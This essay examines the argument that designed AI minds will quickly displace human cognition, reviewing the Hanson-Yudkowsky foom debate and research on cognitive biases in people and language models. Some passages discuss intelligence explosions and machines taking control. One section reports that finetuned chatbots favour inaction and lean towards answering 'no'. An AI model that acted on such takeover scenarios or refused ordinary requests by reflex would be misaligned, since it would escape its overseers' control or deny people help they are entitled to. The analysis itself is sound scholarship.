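# Whether purpose-built artificial minds will quickly outcompete human cognition

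## The argument and what its terms mean

Computers now do many kinds of mental work that only people once did, from arithmetic to writing software, and people have argued for more than 160 years over where this leads. One answer is that artificial minds will soon push human minds aside, because natural selection shaped the brain for a vanished way of life while engineers can shape a machine for the job at hand. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has spent years disputing that answer. Laid out in steps, it runs:

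1. Human thinking is biased, and it runs on a brain of outdated design.
2. Engineers can build artificial minds without these faults.
3. Nothing else in human minds makes up for the faults.
4. Better technologies replace worse ones quickly.

Therefore artificial minds will quickly displace human ones.

"Biased" is used here as psychologists use it, to describe judgement that departs systematically from a stated standard, such as logic or probability theory. Purpose-built artificial minds are those that people design or train to do mental work, which excludes copies of a person's brain.

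The parts of the argument mostly appear in separate sources. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists faulty heuristics (mental shortcuts that misfire) and socially motivated thinking as handicaps of human minds. Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* lists the usual reasons for expecting other software to win: it could lack human biases, scale better, remember more reliably and modify itself more easily. Hanson's blog post *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?* describes and rejects the bluntest version of the argument, that minds evolved to win in a distant past environment couldn't possibly win in a different future one.

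Premises 1 and 2 support the argument only together, since a human fault gives a machine no advantage if the machine shares it. But someone can accept both and still reject premise 3. Hanson does roughly this, arguing that human minds carry a vast inheritance of useful design and knowledge that would take a great deal of work to replace. Premise 4 is a claim about the history of technology, and it is the only one that mentions speed. Because premise 2 uses the word "can" and gives no date, even a sound version of the argument would show only what happens once such machines exist, not when they will exist.

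### Three ways to be outcompeted

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, and no human now has a realistic chance against the best programs. These programs have achieved superiority, meaning that they do the task better than humans. They have not achieved displacement, which would mean taking over the paid work. People still play chess for a living because spectators and sponsors will pay to see two humans compete. Chess programs also have no control, meaning power over what happens. The International Chess Federation writes the rules, and it forbids players to consult a program during a game.

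Chess shows that machines can surpass people without displacing them, but it is no evidence that this usually happens. Customers want a human at the chessboard, while few care whether a human checks their invoices. Machines can also take over work that they do worse than people. Telephone menus handle callers worse than a good receptionist does, but they took over much of the work because they cost so little.

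The first three premises, if true, establish superiority, and the fourth extends the argument to displacement. Establishing control would need a further premise, something like "whoever does the work ends up deciding what happens". Hanson complains that many people skip over these distinctions. They think it obvious that computer-like systems will be more productive in nearly all jobs, and go straight to asking how humans might stay in charge.

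### What counts as quickly

The simplest measure of "quickly" is calendar time. In late 2008, Hanson debated the question on a shared blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts were later published as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself to enormous capability in one burst. Yudkowsky thought this could happen in a week, but said his argument would hold equally well if it took two years.

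He takes a week seriously because of how many steps a processor can run in that time. A 2-gigahertz core runs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He argued that this is a narrow range on the scale of all possible durations, so the time a burst of self-improvement takes is more likely to fall outside it than inside it. Yudkowsky called this a "pretty naive version" of the story. I agree, because the reasoning treats each tenfold increase in duration as about equally likely and leaves out laboratory experiments, chip factories and everything else that doesn't run at the speed of a processor.

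One can also measure time in doublings of the world economy. In a reply beneath *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?*, a commenter who appears to be Hanson prefers this unit to years and expects the future to become very hard to foresee after enough doublings. At 3 percent annual growth, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites Hanson's prediction that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time to between a month and a year. If machines need five doublings to take over most mental work, that would take more than a century at 3 percent growth but only five months at one doubling a month. The two cases are equally gradual when counted in doublings, but the second would not feel gradual to the people living through it.

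The speed of the change matters to the bookkeeper because people need time to respond, for example by retraining or getting a law passed. Yudkowsky sorts the possibilities using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In Yudkowsky's analogy, *k* is the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence.

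- With *k* below one, each improvement costs more than the last and pays less, and in Yudkowsky's illustration people remain cheaper than machines for most skilled mental work.
- With *k* slightly above one, machine labour gradually speeds up the whole economy. The upheaval has no precedent, but it happens on "a timescale which gives humans some chance to react". Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
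- With *k* far above one, a single system rewrites its own software or gets hold of far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory, and people get very little time to respond.

The middle case is more worrying than it sounds if the economy is doubling every month, because parliaments would not pass laws any faster.

### The kinds of machine

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine that can do most or all of the mental work people do, not just a single task such as playing chess. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies.

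The systems now closest to that description grew out of *large language models*, programs that compute what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on them. Such a model is an artificial neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of mostly human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each attempt to improve the prediction. *Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and human raters or an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs, score the attempts. Training then makes the high-scoring kind of behaviour more likely.

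Premise 2 was easier to picture when writers imagined programmers coding a mind line by line. People choose a language model's structure and how to train it, so it counts as purpose-built. But much of what it learns comes from human text, so it may acquire human faults as well as knowledge.

An *emulation*, by contrast, is a working copy of one particular human brain, running on computer hardware. Hanson calls it an "em". In an interview for Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, he said that making one would involve scanning a brain in spatial and chemical detail, modeling how each kind of cell works, and joining the models into one big program that turns input signals into output signals the way the original brain did. If the program were connected to ears and a mouth, you could talk to it or offer it a job. Nobody has done this with a human brain.

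Emulations matter to the argument even if nobody ever builds one, because they separate the effects of hardware from those of software design. A person and a computer program differ in both hardware and mental software. An emulation keeps the human software and changes only the hardware, so any advantage it has over the living person must come from hardware, and any advantage a purpose-built mind has over the emulation must come from the design of its software.

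Much of the advantage usually credited to machines comes from hardware. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips execute billions of steps. An emulation would also benefit from fast chips. Hanson noted in the 2008 debate that both emulations and other AIs could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. Other advantages come from a mind's design. Hanson listed the ability to buy and sell parts of a mind and to reveal its inner workings as proof of honesty, and freedom from bias is another. He argues that once human software can run on the same machines as other AIs, the contest depends on the quality of the software, and human software has the advantage of fitting existing languages, firms, laws and governments.

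Emulations are an imperfect control group. Yudkowsky observed in 2002 that neurons have built-in support for operations such as completing a pattern, and that simulating this support on a computer could take an enormous amount of computation. An emulation may have to do that extra computation all the time, while a program written for the chip need not. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a future in which engineers isolate single modules from uploaded minds and connect them to modules from other uploads. After enough of this, it would be hard to say whether the result is a copy or a design.

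Emulations also make the conclusion ambiguous, because "human minds" could mean living people or human mental software. Hanson is defending the software. In the 2008 debate, he expected cheap emulations and their owners to dominate the world economy soon after emulations arrived. Living people could lose most of their paid work in that future even if Hanson is right about the software.

### From Butler to the 2008 debate

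The worry is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, begins by praising the mechanical appliances of the day, then traces them back to the lever, the wedge and the screw, as a naturalist might trace a species back to its ancestors. Butler thought machines were improving so fast that they were gaining on people daily and would end by enslaving them. *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, by Osborne, notes that he worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* in 1872.

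In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the computer scientist Alan Turing mentioned *Erewhon* by name and said he expected that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statician who had worked with Turing, described how machines could advance this way. He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a still better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

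Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added the trend in computer hardware to the argument. His book *Mind Children* (1988) compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the falling price of computers, and he later likened people and robots to competing species. Moravec did not think the brain's software was trivial. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), he guessed that the aspects of rational thought AI had imitated were about a millionth of the problem.

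Yudkowsky's 2002 paper sets out in full the complaint about the brain's design. Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot make two changes that help together but do harm separately, as programmers routinely do. Deliberate thinking evolved last, on top of older layers that had evolved without it. But the paper also lists probable human advantages over the AIs then foreseeable, including the amount of selection that has shaped the lower levels of the brain. Yudkowsky calls humans "proven software", though a few pages later he suggests they may be "just old software". Premise 3, stated without qualification, is stronger than anything in the paper.

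The two sides have largely kept the positions they took in the 2008 debate. Hanson tried to summarise Yudkowsky's view as one in which an AI reinvents everything from its own architecture and raw data, with little need for what biology and culture had accumulated. Yudkowsky answered that this did not represent his views "even poorly". Two days later he posted a list of his own views. He wrote that a well-designed mind would do more than a human with less data and computing, though it would still need some of both, and that past a certain point it could improve itself. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, took emulations as seriously as Hanson did but was more pessimistic. He concluded that the first government to get them could run huge numbers of loyal copies and end up controlling everyone else.

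Hanson partly accepted premise 1. He wrote that if evolution is a poor designer, there are probably substantial improvements to find. But he denied that we can infer from this how easily anyone will find them, or how much of a mind's power comes from its general structure rather than from the many particular things it has learned. Yudkowsky replied that correcting the visible flaws would be enough to take a machine past the human level. He thought scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that avoiding these would speed up the thinking part of research alone at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

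Nine years later, in August 2017, Hanson put the question to his Twitter followers in two informal polls. Only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software people already wrote. Most of the confidence in the machines came from an expectation that wholly new kinds would appear. Polls of one economist's followers are weak evidence of what other people think, but they suggest that the disagreement is mainly about whether such new kinds will appear. The polls also predate widespread awareness of large language models. These models are arguably one of the new kinds the followers expected, but they learned from human writing, so it is hard to say which side of the argument they support.

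## Cognitive biases in people and in AI systems

Language models learned from the writing of people, whose biases in judgement psychologists have documented for half a century. If the models acquired those biases along with the knowledge, premise 2 is doubtful, at least for the kind of machine that engineers currently know how to build. Premise 1 is also open to question, because psychologists disagree about how many of the biases are really faults.

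### Framing, anchoring and base rates

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 percent chose the certain option, although in both versions it meant that 200 people would live and 400 would die.

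This is a *framing effect*, in which the wording changes the choice while the outcomes stay the same. It violates the standard that preferences should be consistent. David Mandel objected in 2014 that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the two versions different problems. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the wording included "exactly".

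In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman reported an effect that psychologists call *anchoring*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65, even though the wheel carried no information about Africa.

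The framing and anchoring effects have both been replicated. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated versions of the original experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The framing effect was about half its original size, while the anchoring effect was larger than in the original study.

*Base-rate neglect* means ignoring how common something is when judging whether a particular case is an example of it. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues told 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that comes back positive for 5 percent of healthy people. They then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. The most common answer, given by 27 of the 60, was 95 percent. Only 11 gave the right answer, about 2 percent. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about 50 who are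 healthy test positive, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 1-in-51 chance of being ill.

People do better when the question uses counts instead of percentages. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that counts raised the share of correct solutions from 16 to 46 percent. Some of the errors therefore come from the notation, but more than half the answers were still wrong with counts.

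### When a bias is worth having

In *Kluge* (2008), named after an engineer's word for a clumsy workaround, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that cognitive biases are by-products of the mind's poor design. Human memory, he says, brings up whatever fits the present context and can't run a systematic search, so someone who half believes an idea remembers examples that support it more easily than ones that don't. On his account, a better-designed mind would not have such biases.

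Martie Haselton and David Buss offered a different account in *Error Management Theory* (2000). Natural selection favours whoever pays least for their errors, and that need not be whoever makes the fewest. Suppose a walker hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, of which 50 are snakes. Stepping back from nothing costs 1 unit of effort, and failing to step back from a snake costs 100. An even-handed walker steps back only when a snake seems more likely than not. A jumpy one steps back at anything faintly snakelike. With some invented but plausible error rates, they do as follows:

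| Rule | Snakes missed | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2,010 |
| Jumpy | 1 | 300 | 301 | 400 |

The jumpy walker makes ten times as many errors but suffers a fifth as much harm from them. At these error rates, being jumpy is better whenever missing a snake does more harm than about 15 false alarms.

This explains how a bias could evolve, but it doesn't show that a designed mind would need one. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in 2010 that a cautious action doesn't require a mistaken belief. Given the harm of a bite and the effort of stepping back, a walker who judged the odds accurately could step back whenever the chance of a snake exceeded about 1 percent. In a city with no snakes, that walker would lower the estimate and stop stepping back, while the jumpy walker would still leap away from about a third of all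 rustles. A purpose-built mind could estimate how likely an outcome is separately from how bad it would be, as ordinary decision software already does.

Gigerenzer's defence of human shortcuts also applies to machines. He and his colleagues study *fast and frugal heuristics*, simple rules that ignore most of the available information. One of them, Take The Best, judges which of two cities is bigger using only the most reliable clue that separates them, such as whether one is a capital. A 1999 study compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, across 20 such prediction problems. Regression did slightly better on the data used to set its weights, with 77 percent correct against 75 percent for Take The Best. On new data, Take The Best got 71 percent correct and regression 68 percent, because regression had fitted chance features of the original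 sample as well as the real pattern. A computer with a small sample faces the same problem, and statisticians often restrict their models on purpose to avoid it. The advantage of simple rules tends to shrink as the amount of data grows, so they are least useful to AI systems trained on most of the internet.

In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths judge a way of thinking by the expected value of the decisions it leads to, minus the value of the time and computation it uses. By this measure, anchoring can be the best policy. Suppose a first guess is 32 points from the truth, each step of thought halves the remaining error, and the time and computation used in each step are worth 3 points of accuracy. The first three steps remove 16, 8 and 4 points, so they are worth taking. A fourth would remove only 2, so the thinker should stop 4 points short, with an estimate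 still biased towards the first guess. If each step used a tenth as much time and computation, the thinker should continue until half a point remained.

A machine with plentiful computation should therefore have less of this kind of bias, but still some. The theory's weakness is that an analyst who can freely choose how much weight to give mental effort can make almost any mistake look optimal. It is also hard to believe that the Harvard doctors were saving effort sensibly, since one more minute of arithmetic is a very small burden compared with the harm of a wrong diagnosis.

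### Biases in language models

Premise 2 is clearly true of narrow software. A short program that applies Bayes' theorem, the formula behind the Harvard answer, always takes the base rate into account, but it can't take a medical history or break bad news. It is not yet known whether a system general enough to compete for the doctor's whole job can be equally free of bias.

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 language models on eight biases. They wrote 220 scenarios with blanks, filled in each scenario 25 ways, varied how much detail the question gave, and collected more than 2.8 million answers. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. The share also varied widely between biases. For example, o4-mini gave the biased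 answer in about 6 percent of framing cases and 28 percent of stereotyping cases.

Those figures don't show whether the models are more biased than people, because nobody tested people on the same scenarios. The answer key is also debatable in places. One question is whether a photographer is more likely to be the casually dressed Benjamin or the formally dressed James, and only "either" counts as unbiased. If photographers really do dress more casually than average, choosing Benjamin is a sensible use of weak evidence. The models are also dated, and include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which their makers have since replaced.

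Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, their first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct). In the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people, meaning they favoured doing nothing more than people did.

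404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that models chose the altruistic option 99.25 percent of the time on average when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. When it meant taking action, they chose it about half the time, as people did in both cases.

The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Cheung and her colleagues took everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum and asked people and models whether it was wrong to do something and whether it was wrong not to do it. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

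Small changes of format can produce differences like these. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices, and concluded that earlier findings about those choices could not be upheld. This sensitivity makes models' moral outlook harder to study. It also makes their advice worse, since the advice can depend on how the options are labelled, so for premise 2 it counts as another fault, and one that people mostly don't have.

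Some biases would cost a business money. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested language models on a classic stock-ordering problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing the demand. The best order depends on the profit margin. People typically order too few papers when the margin is high and too many when it is low, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small LLaMA-8B, all now old models, made the same mistake. GPT-4 strayed up to 70 percent further from the best order than people do, while GPT-4o came close to it. The errors persisted even when the researchers supplied the correct formula, although simply applying that formula would have produced better orders than either the models or people did.

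### Inherited from people or added in training

A simple explanation is that models copy the biases in human writing. Testing this takes some work because biases could also come from *finetuning*, the further training a chatbot gets after pretraining. Finetuning uses a smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good answers.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or finetuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instructions that other developers had used to finetune them. They trained each model on each set three times, with different random settings, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instructions, which suggests that pretraining shaped the biases more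 than the instructions did.

On a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretrained base scored 0.104, by instructions 0.028, and at random 0.014. All three scores are low, so the models did not form two distinct groups. But the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had finetuned, which makes a fluke less likely.

The experiment can't show that human text causes the biases, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, and either difference could explain the pattern. The biases were also not fully visible after pretraining. One test measured *belief bias*, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on a scale where zero means no bias and a negative score means the opposite bias. Both models scored near zero before finetuning, but after their original finetuning,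 OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and his colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that finetuning then brings out.

The moral biases that Cheung and colleagues studied seem to have a different source. Their last study, as Dolan describes it, compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version finetuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, a version finetuned on data from psychology experiments. The attempt to make a pleasant, harmless assistant is therefore a likelier cause of these biases than the human text.

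The two findings are compatible if different biases have different sources. Models' lean towards "no" is a good candidate for a bias that didn't come from people. Survey researchers have long worried about the opposite tendency in people, to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for that tendency in models and instead found a lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing neutral A/B options to "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

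In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B to study how copying might work. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, they told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These comparisons don't show which currency people like, since anyone would take the larger sum. The models nevertheless favoured Tenits when choosing for themselves, with an effect size of 0.72 standard deviations, and GPT-4o's explanations attributed a preference for Tenits to people every time.

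In an earlier experiment, in which people really did prefer one currency, the models followed the crowd less often as doing so became more expensive. They followed it in 37.5 percent of runs when it cost nothing and in 17 percent when it halved the expected winnings.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then studied *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They showed the models the summary of one of three scientific papers on the subject before offering them bets. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after seeing the summary of the paper that reported the strongest human loss aversion, and 1.04 times as heavily after the one that reported the weakest. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

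The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that matched the paper was partly following that instruction. The papers were also in the prompt, whereas the prophecy concerns papers in the training data. Without a paper in the prompt, GPT-4o weighed losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains.

That is close to the lowest estimate for people. In the three reviews of the human evidence, the typical weight people give to losses relative to gains is 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. Yechiam and a co-author obtained the last figure by reanalyzing the data behind the first. Loss aversion, one of the best-known human biases, may therefore be nearly absent for simple bets with equal stakes. If so, a machine can gain little on such bets by being free of it.

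### Whether newer models are less biased

Bigger models are less biased up to a point. Knipper and colleagues found that the average share of biased answers within the Qwen2.5 family falls from 57 percent in the smallest model to 39 percent at 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 31 percent at 32 billion. It is still 31 percent at 72 billion.

Since then, most of the progress has come from *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their working at length before they answer. Psychologists similarly advise people to slow down and check their first thought. Knipper and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave the biased answer to 18 percent of framing questions, against 40 percent for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. They found no comparable gain on the other biases.

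Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more thinking reduces bias in AI models. The test used 30 management scenarios from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which had examined 20 models for 30 biases using 30,000 such tests. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a trigger, such as an irrelevant number. Kraishan limited how much working each model could write and compared versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without reasoning.

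The reasoning versions were no less biased. Their average bias was 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference small enough to be chance, and no model became reliably less biased as its reasoning grew longer. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that ran in the same direction as in people. Four others leaned the opposite way in every model, but with five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, where the wording still affected the models' answers.

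This experiment is a weak test of long deliberation because the models produced only a paragraph or two of reasoning. GPT-5.1 used about 118 *tokens* (fragments about the length of a short word) whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude averaged at most 620. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested some of those newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang asked the models for five estimates with a weight on each, instead of a single answer. The idea came from research on people, whose judgement sometimes improves when they average several guesses of their own. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 came out in the predicted direction. The only effect big enough to matter by Jhang's own standard was an increase in error.

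Jhang's base-rate problems resemble the Harvard question. In one, a condition affects 1 percent of people, and a test detects 90 percent of real cases but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, as do 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has a 90 in 1,080, or 8.33 percent, chance of being ill. In Jhang's later experiments, prompting a model to set out this arithmetic brought its error close to zero. Asking a model that was already giving several estimates to weight each one raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. In a separate set of questions, the same request widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of one question by 3.88 points. Jhang warns that context can still influence a model whose arithmetic is nearly perfect.

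AI systems now make fewer errors of logic than people do, at least on one test. The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, for example that a man is more likely to be a truck driver who watches birds than a truck driver. Jhang cites a 2026 comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 made this mistake in 18.8 percent of its judgements and people made it in 58.5 percent of theirs.

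The evidence fits a split between questions with a right answer that someone can compute and questions of judgement. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with objective answers but had stronger human-like biases on matters of preference. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can automatically check a probability but not moral advice. Nobody has tested that explanation properly, and reasoning can change moral answers a great deal. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save several, to two models 1,000 times each. The reasoning model o1-mini said to pull the lever in 99.2 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 41.5 percent. This large shift away from inaction shows less bias only if o1-mini would also have said "no" to "Should I leave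 the lever alone?"

Greater capability predicts fewer mistakes in probability and logic, but it doesn't reliably predict that irrelevant wording will stop affecting answers.

### Finding and fixing a machine's biases

Biases are easier to study in a machine than in a person. A person who has read both versions of the disease problem may notice that they pose the same choice, so psychologists usually give each version to a different group and compare averages. A language model can answer both versions thousands of times, in separate sessions with no memory of the other, whereas Casscells asked 60 people a single question.

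In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, none of them current, and found some crude faults. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. When they compared two items, their choice depended on the order of presentation in 30 to 66 percent of cases.

Warning the models in the prompt greatly reduced their preference for the first option, but it made anchoring and similar errors of judgement slightly worse. The researchers then tried *activation steering*, which alters the numbers inside a network while it runs. They compared the internal activity of Llama and Qwen under prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, and subtracted the difference. This reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent.

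Changing the networks in random directions reduced bias almost as much as changing them in the learned directions, which did only 1.6 percent better. This suggests that much of the effect came from disturbing the network at all. Llama kept nearly all its other abilities, but Qwen's scores on other benchmarks fell by an average of 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted its judgement biases.

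People can improve by a similar amount. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that a single session with a training game reduced several biases by about 32 percent immediately and about 24 percent two months later. The measures used for people and machines differ too much for a proper comparison, but there is no sign that biases are easier to reduce in machines. The machine's advantage is that its developers can release a successful fix to every user overnight, whereas people have to be trained individually.

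Some fixes take very little effort. Kraishan added one line telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering, and anchoring fell on all five anchoring scenarios. Five is too few to be sure, but anyone with some computing time can test it on a thousand more.

Someone still has to decide which biases to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's shortcuts succeed in many circumstances, so developers should ask how well each one works in practice before removing it. For example, if a manager asks whether to spend more than 74 percent of a budget on something, that anchor may hint at what is normal. Jhang's anchoring test allows for this by presenting the same number once as the output of a random generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. A good adviser should ignore the number in the first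 case but might reasonably use it in the second.

Premise 2 of the displacement argument needs weaker wording. Engineers can't count on training on human text to produce a mind without human faults, and finetuning can add faults that people don't have. They can expect the mind's faults to be easy to find and, once someone has found a remedy, easy to correct in every copy. That could become a real advantage over people, who must each learn the lesson again. But copies of one model may also share a bias, in which case asking another copy won't help. Human professions have this problem to a lesser degree, since doctors make different mistakes and a second opinion often catches them.

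## The brain's design limits and the advantages of a built mind

Premise 1 concerns flaws in the brain itself as well as its biases. The brain's parts are slow, it can't grow to suit a job, and much of its layout dates from animals that lived very differently. Premise 2 is that engineers can do better. Some of these limits come from the brain's design and others from its material, and the difference affects what the argument can prove.

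### Why old designs persist

Natural selection changes a species in small steps, and each step normally has to be useful, or at least harmless, to the organism that carries it. Yudkowsky illustrates this constraint with the genetic code. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter codons. The 64 codons stand for only 20 building blocks and a stop signal, so many are synonyms. Giving one synonym a new meaning would let cells make new kinds of protein, but it would also garble every existing protein whose gene uses that codon, unless all those genes switched to another synonym at the same time. Such changes have happened only rarely in nature, for example in the tiny genomes of mitochondria.

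Engineers can plan the whole change in advance. In 2019 Jason Chin's laboratory in Cambridge built a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* with more than 18,000 codons replaced by synonyms. This freed three codons, which the laboratory later used to add artificial building blocks to proteins. The new strain took about 1.6 times as long as the old one to double in number. The redundancy that Yudkowsky calls inefficient also limits the damage from copying errors, because many of them turn a codon into one of its synonyms and leave the protein unchanged. Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst calculated in 1998 that only about one random code in a million would limit the damage from errors as well as the real one does.

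The human eye is a more familiar disputed case. Its light-sensitive cells face away from the light, and the nerve fibres that carry their signals lie in front of them. The fibres leave the eye through a hole, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's eye has its fibres behind the light-sensitive cells, so it has no blind spot. Richard Dawkins used the human arrangement in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) as an example of something no engineer would choose.

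Biologists have since found uses for some of the tissue in front of the retina's light receptors. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues showed that long cells running through the retina guide light past the other layers like optical fibres. In 2014 Amichai Labin and colleagues found that these cells direct red and green light to the cones, which see colour, while more of the blue light leaks to the rods, which work in the dark. Neither finding shows that the layout is good. We would expect light guides if selection kept patching an arrangement it couldn't replace, and the blind spot is still there. But it would have been wrong to dismiss all the tissue in front of the receptors as an obstacle.

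Yudkowsky similarly warns against assuming that a machine could do without parts of the brain that seem to serve a single human purpose, such as the region that recognises faces. Evidence from people with brain damage suggests that this region also supports other fine visual expertise, like telling similar objects apart. He expects designers to tidy up the human brain's structure, but advises them to do it with "a healthy dose of anxiety".

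The body also limits the brain. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that a larger brain would give off more heat, need longer connections and have to fit through the birth canal. Neurons can't shrink much either. Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated in 2005 that nerve fibres thinner than about 0.1 micrometres would fire at random, because a few molecular channels opening by chance could set them off. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but even in the fastest kind, speed rises only in proportion to diameter. Doubling the speed therefore takes four times the cross-section, and a skull has room for only a few such fibres.

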